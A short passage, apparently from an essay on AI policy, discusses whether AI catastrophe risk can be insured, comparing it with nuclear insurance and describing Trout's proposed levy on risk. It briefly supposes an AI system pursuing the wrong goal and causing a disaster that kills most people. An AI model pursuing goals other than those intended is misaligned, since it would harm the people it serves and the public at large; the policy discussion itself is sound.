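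Insurance is possible without accident statistics, as the nuclear insurers' 1-in-400 estimate shows. But engineers could work out how a pump or valve might fail and follow the consequences through a reactor, and nobody can yet do the same for an AI system that pursues the wrong goal. An insurer could price the parts of the risk it understood, such as how well a developer guards its models, and would have to guess at the rest.

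No pool can pay for a disaster that kills most people. Trout notes that even a government would be judgment-proof in this case, so his fee would be a levy on risk, not insurance in the usual sense. Retrospective premiums would add no incentive, because the developers who owed them would probably be dead.
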